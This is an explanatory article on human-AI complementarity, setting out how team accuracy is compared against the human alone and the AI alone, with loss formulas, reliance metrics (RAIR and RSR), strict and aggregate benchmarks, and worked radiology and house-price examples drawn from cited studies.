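# Human-AI complementarity as a measure of team performance

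## What human-AI complementarity means

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person using an AI system makes more accurate decisions than either the person or the system would alone. Researchers in human-AI interaction mostly study it in settings where the system advises and a person decides. For example, a doctor planning a discharge might see a prediction of whether the patient will soon be back in hospital, and a judge considering bail might see a prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend. Complementarity is a demanding standard because the doctor using the system must be more accurate than the system alone, as well as more accurate than the doctor was without it.

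The hope behind human-AI complementarity is that people and AI systems make different mistakes. A radiologist can talk to the patient and look up the medical history. An AI system may have only the pixels of the X-ray, but it has learned from a very large number of X-rays. If the two go wrong on different cases, each can in principle make up for some of the other's errors. In everyday English, "complementary" describes this difference in strengths, but in this field "complementarity" usually refers to the result of working together. A doctor and an AI system with very different strengths have not achieved complementarity if they do worse together than the AI system does alone.

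The term reached the field largely through two papers that the computer scientist Gagan Bansal and colleagues posted in 2020 and presented at conferences in 2021. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used "complementary performance" for a team that is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. They pointed out that many earlier studies had reported an improvement when the team beat the human, although the AI alone would have done better still. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argued that developers should optimise the whole team's performance rather than the AI's accuracy alone, much as the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had already written in *Beyond Accuracy* of "complementarity" between a human and an AI who know when to complement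 one another, but Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, trace the current interest in it to the two papers presented in 2021.

Researchers who pool the findings of many experiments tend to call the same result synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define human-AI synergy as a human-AI group doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone, by analogy with "strong synergy" in groups of people. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "synergy" and "complementarity" to mean the same thing. A claim of synergy is therefore a claim of complementarity, provided that the group is compared with both the human alone and the AI alone.

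### Loss, ground truth and the formula

Accuracy can only be measured on cases that have a correct answer, called the ground truth. The ground truth can become known after the decision. For example, a hospital may predict whether a patient will come back, and a researcher can score that prediction once the hospital finds out.

The usual formal version comes from Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, a preprint whose journal version followed in 2025. They start from the loss, which is a number for how wrong an answer is. For questions with a right and a wrong answer, the loss on a case can simply be 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. For an estimate, such as the price of a house, it can be the distance in dollars between the estimate and the true price. Averaging over all n cases gives the overall loss:

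L = (1/n) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first case, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. With the 0-or-1 loss, this average is just the error rate. The researcher computes it three times over the same cases: for the human alone, for the AI alone, and for the team, meaning the human who makes the final decision after using the AI. Complementarity holds when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

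where "min" stands for the smaller of the two numbers in the braces. The inequality is strict, so a team that only ties with its better member does not achieve complementarity.

Hemmer and colleagues turn this condition into a yes-or-no score, complementary team performance, or CTP. The score is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. (The abbreviation goes back at least to a literature review by some of the same researchers, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*.) A yes-or-no score gives the same 1 to a team that barely beats its better member and to a team that halves the errors. For that reason it helps to report the size of the difference as well:

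complementarity gain = min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(team)

A positive gain means complementarity, zero means a tie, and a negative gain means the better member would have done better alone. Hemmer and colleagues call this gain the "complementarity effect", and Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses the same difference to define complementarity for one human and one AI. Both versions require the team to have a lower average loss than whichever member does better over the whole set of cases, although stricter benchmarks exist.

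Whether a team shows complementarity can depend on the choice of loss. Suppose an AI system that screens scans for tumours raises 10 false alarms and misses 10 tumours. The team raises 15 false alarms and misses 6 tumours, and the human alone makes more errors of each kind than either the AI or the team. If every error counts equally, the team makes 21 errors to the AI's 20, so there is no complementarity. If a missed tumour counts five times as much as a false alarm, the team's total is 45 and the AI's is 60, so there is complementarity. Both calculations are valid, but they reflect different judgments about what kind of accuracy matters, so a report that a team "achieved complementarity" is incomplete unless it states the loss used.

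### An example with ten cases

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each examine the same ten scans for a broken bone, without seeing each other's answers. Both are right on 5 scans, only the radiologist is right on 2, and only the AI on 3. The radiologist is therefore right on 7 scans and the AI on 8, so their losses are 0.30 and 0.20. The AI is the better member, so a team has to get its loss below 0.20 to show complementarity.

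Now suppose the radiologist reads many scans with the same mix of easy and hard cases, and sees the AI's answer before deciding on each one. The table shows three possible results.

| Who decides | Correct | Loss | Complementarity gain | CTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 70% | 0.30 | | |
| AI alone | 80% | 0.20 | | |
| Team that scores 75% | 75% | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Team that copies the AI every time | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
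| Team that scores 90% | 90% | 0.10 | +0.10 | 1 |

The team that scores 75% does better than the radiologist alone, which benefits patients, but it makes five more errors per hundred scans than the AI alone. The team that scores 90% makes ten fewer errors per hundred scans than the AI alone, and it is the only one of the three that achieves complementarity.

These scores differ because of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagree. In every hundred scans of this kind, they agree on 50 and are both right. On the other 50 they disagree, and the radiologist is right on 20 and the AI on 30. If the radiologist keeps the answers on which they agree, the team's score depends on how the radiologist settles the 50 disagreements. Tossing a coin for each would get about 25 right, for a total of about 75%. Always siding with the AI would get 30 right, for 80%. To reach 90%, the radiologist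 has to settle 40 of the 50 correctly, which takes some ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Augmentation and complementarity

A team shows augmentation when it does better than the human alone, whether or not it also beats the AI. All three teams in the table show it, including the one in which the radiologist copies the AI every time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve a great deal by deferring to it, so doctors or analysts whose accuracy an AI tool reportedly "improved" may have added nothing of their own.

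Campagner and colleagues split complementarity into two conditions. The team must be more accurate than the human, which they call human augmentation, and more accurate than the AI, which they call AI augmentation. A team with complementarity therefore always shows human augmentation, but the reverse is only sometimes true. A team that beats the human also beats the AI if the human is the better member, but it may not if the AI is better, as in the example.

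To tell complementarity from augmentation, a researcher has to measure the AI alone, and many studies do not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating review of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 measurements of the difference between a human-AI team and the human alone. Only 171 measurements in the collection also came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can support only a claim of augmentation, however large the improvement.

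Augmentation is sometimes the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues give the case in which full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, the court can only choose between a judge with the tool and a judge without it, and measuring augmentation shows which is more accurate. The argument for the higher standard applies where there is more freedom to choose. Bansal and colleagues write in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds utility to the decision process. If either member alone would be more accurate and cheaper, the team has to be justified by something other than accuracy.

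Complementarity includes a comparison with the AI deciding alone, although the usual reason for keeping a person in charge is that the AI must not decide alone. The comparison is still informative when that option is unavailable. A negative gain against the AI measures how much accuracy the court or hospital gives up, under the current arrangement, by having a person make the final decision. The institution may have good reasons to accept that loss, and it may also find a better way for the person and the AI to work together.

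### What the definition presupposes

The formula applies to a prediction task, which has a set of cases, a set of possible answers and a correct answer for each case. Medical diagnosis fits this well when a later test establishes the correct answer. When no such test exists, researchers may use expert consensus as the ground truth, as Campagner and colleagues mention. The loss then measures distance from that consensus, so it is only as reliable as the consensus itself.

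The definition does not directly fit tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay or designing an image. For these tasks, researchers can replace the loss with a quality score and compare the human, the AI and the team in the same way. Open-ended tasks like these made up about 10% of the measurements in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Ferrario and colleagues note that the definition extends from losses to other objectives, such as payoffs. It still requires a score that applies equally to all three.

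Each member must also be able to do the task alone, or there is nothing to compare the team with. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out work that only a person and an AI system together can do. The formula is also undefined for such work, because one or both of the individual losses do not exist.

The way the human and the AI work together has to stay fixed while the researcher measures the team's performance. Ferrario and colleagues call this the interaction protocol, which specifies how the human consults the AI and uses its output. It would cover, for instance, whether the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and whether the screen shows how confident the AI is. They allow different qualified people to take part over time, as long as the task, the protocol and the AI stay the same. Complementarity is thus a property of a particular arrangement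 on a particular set of cases, so a vendor could not advertise it to every customer as a property of the AI system. If the hospital in the example replaced its AI with one that scores 92% alone, the team's old result of 90% would no longer count as complementarity, and the hospital would have to measure the team again with the new system.

A protocol may let the team reach an answer that neither member gave at first. Hemmer and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI whose output is "no cancer". After the radiologist looks at the parts of the scan that most influenced the AI's output, the two may together reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. With numerical estimates, averaging can have the same effect. If a house is worth $300,000, and the human estimates $280,000 and the AI $330,000, the average of $305,000 is closer than either estimate. Many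 studies of reliance on AI allow only a choice between the human's answer and the AI's. The definition of complementarity covers both kinds of protocol.

The human makes the final decision. Some researchers use "team" to mean two equal partners, but Ferrario and colleagues use it for the human who is responsible for the prediction after interacting with the AI. Their usage fits most of the evidence, since people made the final decision after receiving input from the AI in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024. A system that decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person is a different arrangement, because no person decides the cases it keeps. Its overall accuracy may still be higher than that of the person or the AI alone.

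## Whether to measure trust, reliance or team performance

Comparing losses is one way to find out whether an AI system helps the people who use it. Researchers have also asked people how much they trust the system and recorded how often they follow its advice. These measures can give conflicting results for the same group of people. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that collected all three. About 200 participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's output. Afterwards everyone rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

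| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 53.94% | 56.30% |
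| Accuracy of the AI alone | 50% | 50% |

The explanations had no detectable effect on trust. They made people more willing to switch to correct advice, although the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Neither group achieved complementarity, because participants' accuracy after the advice did not differ significantly from their own accuracy before it. A researcher who collected only one of these measures could have reported no effect, an improvement or a failure, depending on the measure.

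### Trust

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Reliance here means expecting someone or something to keep performing as it should. People are disappointed when a lamp they rely on fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. A patient who trusts a physician expects competence and also expects the physician to act in the patient's interest. If the physician does not, the patient can reasonably feel betrayed and demand an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and proposals include goodwill, commitment and responsibility.

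The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI systems cannot supply it. As Durán and Pozzi present the argument, Ryan considers three accounts of trust:

- On the affective account, the trusted party is moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. This requires motives and feelings, which AI systems lack.
- On the normative account, the trusted party has a duty to do what they were trusted to do, and deserves blame if they fail. This requires moral responsibility, which AI systems also lack.
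- On the rational choice account, to trust someone is just to calculate that they will probably perform as expected. An AI system can meet this condition, but then there is no longer any difference between trusting it and relying on it.

Ryan concludes that people should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", or drop the term. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a more practical worry, that companies could escape responsibility by blaming the systems they built.

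Others think that trust in AI makes sense. Some attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. Andrea Ferrario, who led the 2026 paper on complementarity and epistemology, had earlier argued with other colleagues that a physician trusts a system, in a simple sense, once she relies on it without continuing to check it. Philip Nickel thinks the physician gives the system some of her authority to settle questions, while its developers are morally obliged to make it work properly. Margit Sutrop holds that the real objects of trust are the people and institutions behind the system. Durán and Pozzi see problems with all of these views. For example, minimal agency may not be enough to make a system answerable for its errors. People also rely on many things without constantly checking them, so it is unclear why ceasing to check should turn reliance into trust.

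An evaluator can study a system's reliability without settling whether a machine can deserve trust. Durán and Pozzi point out that everyone who defends trust in AI accepts that the system must be reliable to some degree.

Ryan's objection applies less to trust questionnaires, since they record an attitude that people really have, even if it is confused. But people's attitudes and behaviour can differ. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser and still reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

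In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores still correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425). The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is informative but can't replace observation. Participants who used the evidence behind the AI's advice more also tended to report relying on the system less, so low scores may sometimes come from people who are using the system carefully.

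Even a trust questionnaire that predicted people's behaviour perfectly would not show whether that behaviour improved their decisions. In the hotel review experiment, participants who reported more trust were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Both relationships were small, and they affect accuracy in opposite directions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. To judge whether a rise in radiologists' trust is good, a hospital also needs to know when they follow the system and when the system is right.

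### Reliance

Experiments on reliance record what people do with an AI's advice. The person must choose either their own answer or the AI's as the final one. Ferrario and colleagues call the first choice self-reliance and the second AI reliance. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the philosophers' because it refers to a choice that a researcher can observe. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong.

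The simplest way to score appropriate reliance is to count how often people do this across all cases. Schemmer and colleagues object that the count includes cases in which the AI merely confirmed what the person already thought. If a radiologist and an AI system both see a fracture, the radiologist's correct final answer is no evidence that she can tell good advice from bad. There is also an ethical difference between a patient whom the radiologist would have misdiagnosed anyway and one whom she misdiagnosed because the AI talked her out of the right answer. To separate such cases, the researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice, and they leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. They then calculate two rates:

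Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switches to correct advice ÷ cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong

The earlier example of the radiologist and the AI system shows how the rates work. In every hundred scans, both were right on 50, only the AI was right on 30, and only the radiologist was right on 20. Suppose two radiologists, Dr Adams and Dr Brown, both start with these results. Dr Adams follows advice readily, with a RAIR of 90% and an RSR of 40%. Dr Brown is stubborn, with a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 90%.

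| | Agreed and right | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 50 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 20 | 85 |
| Dr Brown | 50 | 12 of 30 | 18 of 20 | 80 |

The AI alone gets 80 right, so Dr Adams achieves complementarity and Dr Brown only ties with the AI. Their rates are the same two numbers swapped, but there are more scans on which only the AI is right, so a high RAIR is worth more here. Schemmer and colleagues express the comparison with the AI as a condition. The correct answers that the person saves by resisting wrong advice must outnumber the ones lost by rejecting correct advice:

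RSR × (cases only the person gets right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases only the AI gets right)

Dr Adams meets this condition, since 8 > 3, but Dr Brown does not, since 18 is not greater than 18. The condition assumes that nothing changes in cases where the radiologist and the AI agree. It also tests only whether the team beats the AI, and complementarity requires the team to beat the human as well. To beat the human, the team must gain more correct answers by switching to the AI's advice than it loses by following wrong advice. Both radiologists meet this second condition, Dr Adams by 27 to 12 and Dr Brown by 12 to 2.

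A change to the system can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered to the AI, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise (the reduction in RSR could be from 1.0% to 24.6%), but the pattern is a reason to report both rates.

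A single score that combines responses to correct and incorrect advice can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI system is usually right, people can improve their overall score by agreeing with it more often.

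Schoeffer and colleagues separate how much people rely on an AI system from how well they do so. Suppose an AI system is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows its advice on 7 of the 10. The amount of reliance is fixed, but the person's score depends on which 7 they follow. If the AI is right on all 7, the person overrides its 3 errors and scores 100%. If the person follows all 3 wrong recommendations and 4 correct ones, the score is 40%. A person who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice would score 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

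Two explanations can also produce the same accuracy while changing reliance in opposite directions. In another of their examples, the AI is again right 70% of the time, and people who follow half of its advice at random score 50%. One type of explanation leads people to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, which raises their accuracy to 60%. Another type leads them to follow 90% of the advice and override only correct recommendations, which also raises their accuracy to 60%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would call the two explanations equally good.

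Schoeffer and colleagues calculate a quality score that runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible for a given amount of reliance, to 1, the best possible. The score does not correct for chance. With this AI system, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad would get about 0.3 when following 70% of the advice and 0.5 when following half of it. It therefore helps to also report the score that random choice would have achieved.

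An advantage of their method is that nobody has to answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer changes the task, since people may become attached to that answer, and that this may explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. Many real decisions also lack this step. Without a first answer, though, a researcher cannot tell when the advice changed someone's mind. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used a first answer, and that the field had not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. About ten studies scored final decisions against the correctness of the advice, another ten used the two rates, and two used a more detailed classification.

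Finally, a poor rate does not always mean that someone chose poorly. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, its errors are random, and its user is less accurate. Nobody can detect random errors, so, as Schemmer and colleagues note, the user should always follow the advice. Doing so gives them an RSR of zero. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that "appropriate reliance" has come to mean too many things, and propose separate terms for reliance judged by its outcome and reliance judged by the strategy behind it.

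### Team performance

Complementarity is more general than reliance because it also covers answers that neither member proposed, such as the averaged house price and the benign tumour described earlier. A team that can only choose between its members' two answers can at best pick the better one every time, but a third answer may be better than both.

RAIR and RSR do not capture these improvements. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system are both wrong on the same 10 of every 100 scans, and examining the AI's output leads the radiologist to the right diagnosis on 4 of them. Four more patients get a correct diagnosis, which lowers the team's loss but leaves both rates unchanged. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases deliberately because they consider them a matter of collaboration more than reliance.

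Comparing losses also avoids some of the disputes described above. Ferrario and colleagues write that complementarity gives researchers an easily understood quantitative measure and has helped shift attention away from contested ideas such as trust in AI. A hospital can count errors without deciding whether a machine can have goodwill or which definition of appropriate reliance is best, and the result is in units the hospital cares about.

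Reliance researchers themselves use team performance to decide when reliance is appropriate. Because perfect RAIR and RSR are out of reach in practice, Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate at any combination of the two that achieves complementarity, meaning that the team outperforms both of its members. The participants in their experiment did not meet this threshold, even though explanations had improved their RAIR.

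### What is left of the question about trust

Suppose a hospital has shown that its radiologists are right on 90% of scans when they use an AI system, which is better than either manages alone. A patient is told that her wrist is not broken. The 90% figure gives her some reason to be confident, but it is an average, so she cannot tell from it whether her scan is among the 10% that the team gets wrong. Similarly, when a radiologist disagrees with the AI, the team's score does not show which of them is right. Ferrario and colleagues point out more generally that the score depends on ground truth, which is not available when people have to decide, since they would not need the AI's prediction if it were. They use a theory called computational reliabilism to approach the separate problem of how far a good record justifies accepting the next answer.

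Sometimes a person can check an AI system's answer directly. Fok and Weld describe one that predicts whether a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Following the path is much quicker than solving the maze, so the user can catch a wrong path without having to trust the system. But they argue that most tasks researchers study, including medical tasks and predicting whether someone will reoffend, do not allow this kind of check, so people still have to decide whether to accept an answer they cannot verify.

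Some doubts about AI systems have little to do with accuracy. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that classified people as criminals from photographs of their faces, reportedly with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. A judge and this network might well achieve complementarity, but the objection would be just as strong. Complementarity can therefore replace only the part of trust that concerns performance.

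Defenders of trust measures can also argue that a team exists only if people are willing to use the system. Participants in an experiment see the AI's advice because the researcher shows it to them, whereas a radiologist who distrusts a tool may never open it. A hospital could use a trust questionnaire to detect this problem before buying the tool, so trust is worth measuring as well as performance, particularly before deployment. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can count how often people open it and follow its advice, which is more direct than asking how they feel.

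The case for reliance measures is stronger, because they can reveal problems that a good team score hides. Dr Adams achieved complementarity with 85 correct scans out of 100. However, her RSR of 40% means that she gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice on 12 of the 20 scans on which only she was right. The hospital might still prefer her to work with the AI rather than alone, since she also corrected 27 of her own errors. But it would have good reason to help her resist wrong advice. If the hospital records her first answers as well as her final ones, it can calculate the team's loss and both rates from the same scans.

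## Choosing the benchmark the team has to beat

If a radiologist scores 70% alone, an AI system scores 80% alone, and the two score 90% together, the team has achieved complementarity on the usual definition but not on a stricter one. The two definitions use different benchmarks, where a benchmark is the loss that the team has to get below.

The usual benchmark is the better member's average loss, which theoretical work such as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses. Ferrario instead compares the team with an imaginary chooser who takes the better of the two answers in every case. Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate, but finds the second, stricter one useful where errors in individual cases matter, as in medical diagnosis or court decisions.

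### Averaging first or comparing first

Write h₁ for the human's loss on the first case, a₁ for the AI's loss on it, and so on up to the last case, n. The two benchmarks are:

aggregate benchmark = min{L(human), L(AI)}

case-by-case benchmark = (1/n) × (min{h₁, a₁} + min{h₂, a₂} + … + min{hₙ, aₙ})

The aggregate benchmark is the smaller of the two members' average losses, while the case-by-case benchmark is the average of the smaller loss on each case.

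The case-by-case benchmark is never easier to beat than the aggregate benchmark. On any case, the smaller of the two losses is no larger than the human's loss, so the average of these smaller losses, which is the case-by-case benchmark, is no larger than L(human). By the same reasoning, it is no larger than L(AI). It is therefore no larger than the smaller of L(human) and L(AI), which is the aggregate benchmark. The two benchmarks are equal only when one member does at least as well as the other on every case.

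In the earlier example of ten scans, the AI was the better member, with a loss of 0.2. Every scan had at least one right answer, so the imaginary chooser makes no errors. A team that is right on 9 of the 10 scans has a loss of 0.1, which gives:

gain against the aggregate benchmark = 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1

gain against the case-by-case benchmark = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

Even a team that got all ten scans right would only tie with the chooser.

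The verdicts can also differ when answers are better or worse by degrees. Ferrario describes a team with a gain of +1 against the aggregate benchmark and −1 against the case-by-case one. Losses like these produce that result:

| | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AI alone | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer on each case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

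The team's average loss is half that of either member. In both cases, however, one member had a perfect answer and the team's answer was worse.

The choice of benchmark affects whether a team passes, but not which of two teams is more accurate. As long as the members' own answers stay the same, each benchmark is a fixed number, so the team with the lower loss has the larger gain over either one.

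### When a team can beat the case-by-case benchmark

Ferrario proves that a team cannot beat the case-by-case benchmark by choosing between its members' answers. On each case, the team's loss is either the human's or the AI's, so it is at least as large as the smaller of the two, and the team's average loss cannot fall below the benchmark. This holds for any task and any loss function. Even a person who relies on the AI appropriately in every case achieves a gain of zero.

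A team can beat the aggregate benchmark just by choosing well between the human's answers and the AI's. The radiologist who scored 90% did so without making any new diagnosis. Ferrario would call this good selection and reserve "complementarity" for teams that improve on the answers they start with.

With numerical estimates, a team can improve on both answers by blending them. If the true value is 100 and the two guesses are 90 and 110, their average is exactly right, although each guess is off by 10. This works only if the guesses lie on opposite sides of the truth. If they are 105 and 110, every blend is at least 5 too high, so none is better than the lower guess. The blend also needs suitable weights. If the human guesses 80 and the AI 104, a plain average gives 92, which is twice as far from the truth as the AI's guess, but a blend with one sixth of the weight on the human's guess gives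 100.

Ferrario derives the best fixed weight for a whole set of cases, using squared error as the loss. Let d be the human's guess minus the AI's guess on a case, and e the AI's guess minus the truth. Then:

best weight on the human = −(sum of d × e) ÷ (sum of d²)

In the last example, d is −24 and e is 4, so the weight is 96/576, or one sixth. If the formula gives a number below 0, the best blend is the AI's guess alone, and if it gives a number above 1, the best blend is the human's guess alone. A weight strictly between 0 and 1 means that the human's disagreements tend to correct the AI's errors. The blend then has a lower average loss than either member, so it beats the aggregate benchmark. It may still lose to the case-by-case benchmark, because it uses the same weight for every case, while the chooser can switch from case to case. Researchers need the true values to calculate the weight,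 so in practice they estimate it from past cases.

Blending is less powerful for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a broken wrist at 60% and the AI puts it at 70%. Any blend of the two lies between 60% and 70%, so no blend is closer to the truth than the AI's answer if the wrist is broken, or than the radiologist's if it isn't. A house's price can lie between two guesses, but the correct answer here is always 0% or 100%. Ferrario shows that no blend of this kind can beat the case-by-case benchmark under any loss that never falls as a probability moves away from the correct answer. Most common losses meet this condition, including squared error and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

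A team can avoid this result by giving a probability outside the range. If the radiologist and the AI used independent evidence, and the chance of a break was 50% beforehand, their two estimates together imply a probability of about 78%. (The odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1 multiply to 3.5 to 1.) Ferrario describes a rule that pushes blended probabilities away from 50% in this way. If the wrist is broken, the squared error falls to 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the AI. If it is not broken, the error is 0.60, compared with 0.36 for the radiologist. In Ferrario's simulations with cross-entropy, a few confident mistakes could cancel out many small improvements.

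Ferrario's finding that interpolation cannot produce complementarity in binary classification applies only to the case-by-case benchmark. Suppose two patients both have a broken wrist. The radiologist gives probabilities of 90% and 30%, and the AI gives 30% and 90%. Each has an average squared error of 0.25. Averaging their predictions gives 60% for both patients and an error of 0.16, which is better than either member alone. It is still worse than the case-by-case benchmark, which uses the better prediction for each patient and has an error of 0.01. The finding is therefore compatible with experiments that report complementarity in the usual sense, where the team outperforms each member's average.

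Both benchmarks extend to groups with several people and AI systems. The aggregate benchmark becomes the loss of the best single member, and the chooser picks the group's best answer on each case. Ferrario proves that the results about choosing and about yes-or-no questions still hold for these groups.

### Splitting the possible gain in two

Hemmer and colleagues keep the aggregate benchmark as the pass mark and use the case-by-case one to analyse how much a team could improve. The most a team can gain is the whole loss of its better member, since a perfect team has a loss of zero. They split this amount into two parts:

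- The inherent potential is what the team could gain by always picking the better of the two answers. It equals the aggregate benchmark minus the case-by-case benchmark.
- The collaborative potential is what the team could gain by improving on both answers. It equals the case-by-case benchmark.

In one example, an AI makes 13 errors on 25 cases and a human makes 15, with both wrong on 5 of the cases. The human could therefore correct 8 of the AI's errors, which are the inherent potential. The 5 shared errors are the collaborative potential. Working together, they make 9 errors. The team corrects 3 of the 8 and 3 of the 5, but it also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right. The net gain is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 fewer errors, or 31% of the possible 13.

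The same team does worse than the case-by-case benchmark, making 9 errors to the chooser's 5. It was right on 3 cases that both members got wrong, but wrong on 7 that at least one member got right. When answers are either right or wrong, a team beats the chooser if and only if cases of the first kind outnumber cases of the second.

Hemmer and colleagues also measured both parts in an experiment on house prices. Participants estimated the price of each of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimate, and then adjusted it to give a final answer. Everyone had basic facts about each house, such as its size and location. About half of the 101 participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. The loss is the average distance from the listed price.

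| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone (aggregate benchmark) | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Case-by-case benchmark | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Gain against the aggregate benchmark | +$2,985 | +$15,071 |
| Gain against the case-by-case benchmark | −$40,010 | −$46,899 |

The photographs reduced the team's loss by about $12,000, and only the team with photographs was significantly better than the AI. Yet its gain against the case-by-case benchmark was worse, because the photographs also improved people's own estimates and so gave the imaginary chooser better answers to choose from. The chooser's loss fell by about $19,000, more than the team's.

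The same thing happened when the researchers paired people with two image classifiers that were equally accurate but made different errors. The team's error rate was 14.6% with the classifier whose errors overlapped less with people's, and 24.7% with the other. With the first classifier, the team beat the aggregate benchmark by 12.1 percentage points instead of 1.9, but fell short of the case-by-case benchmark by 12.8 points instead of 4.5. A developer who tried to maximise the case-by-case gain would have rejected both the photographs and the classifier that led to fewer team errors. The case-by-case benchmark is therefore a poor guide for comparing designs that change the members' own answers.

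Under Hemmer and colleagues' split, any case on which the team does worse than the AI counts as a collaborative loss if the AI is the better member overall. This includes cases in which the person stuck with their own wrong answer, which most people would call a mistake in choosing. The collaborative part was negative in every condition of both experiments, even though teams sometimes improved on both answers. On three of the 15 houses, the average team estimate with photographs or without them was more accurate than either member's. A negative figure therefore doesn't show that people and AI systems failed to produce better answers together. It's more informative to report separately how much the team gained by improving on both answers and how much it lost by departing from the better member's answer.

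### Whether an all-knowing chooser is a fair standard

The argument for the stricter benchmark is that an average can hide avoidable errors. If a radiologist correctly saw a tumour and then changed her mind because of the AI, the team had the right answer and discarded it. Doing better than the AI overall doesn't help that patient. Ferrario makes a similar point about workflows with several AI systems, which may beat the best single system on average while ignoring the best available answer in important cases.

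However, the case-by-case benchmark is also an average. A team can beat it by doing much better than both members on some cases, even if it does worse than one of them on others. Whichever benchmark it uses, a hospital that wants to protect individual patients has to look at the cases in which one member was right but the team was wrong.

A more basic problem is that the chooser knows the truth, so the benchmark counts lucky guesses as well as knowledge. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each is wrong half the time, but both are wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the case-by-case benchmark is an error rate of 25%. With five people it is about 3%. Yet no way of combining their answers could be expected to bring the error rate below 50%, because all of them are guessing.

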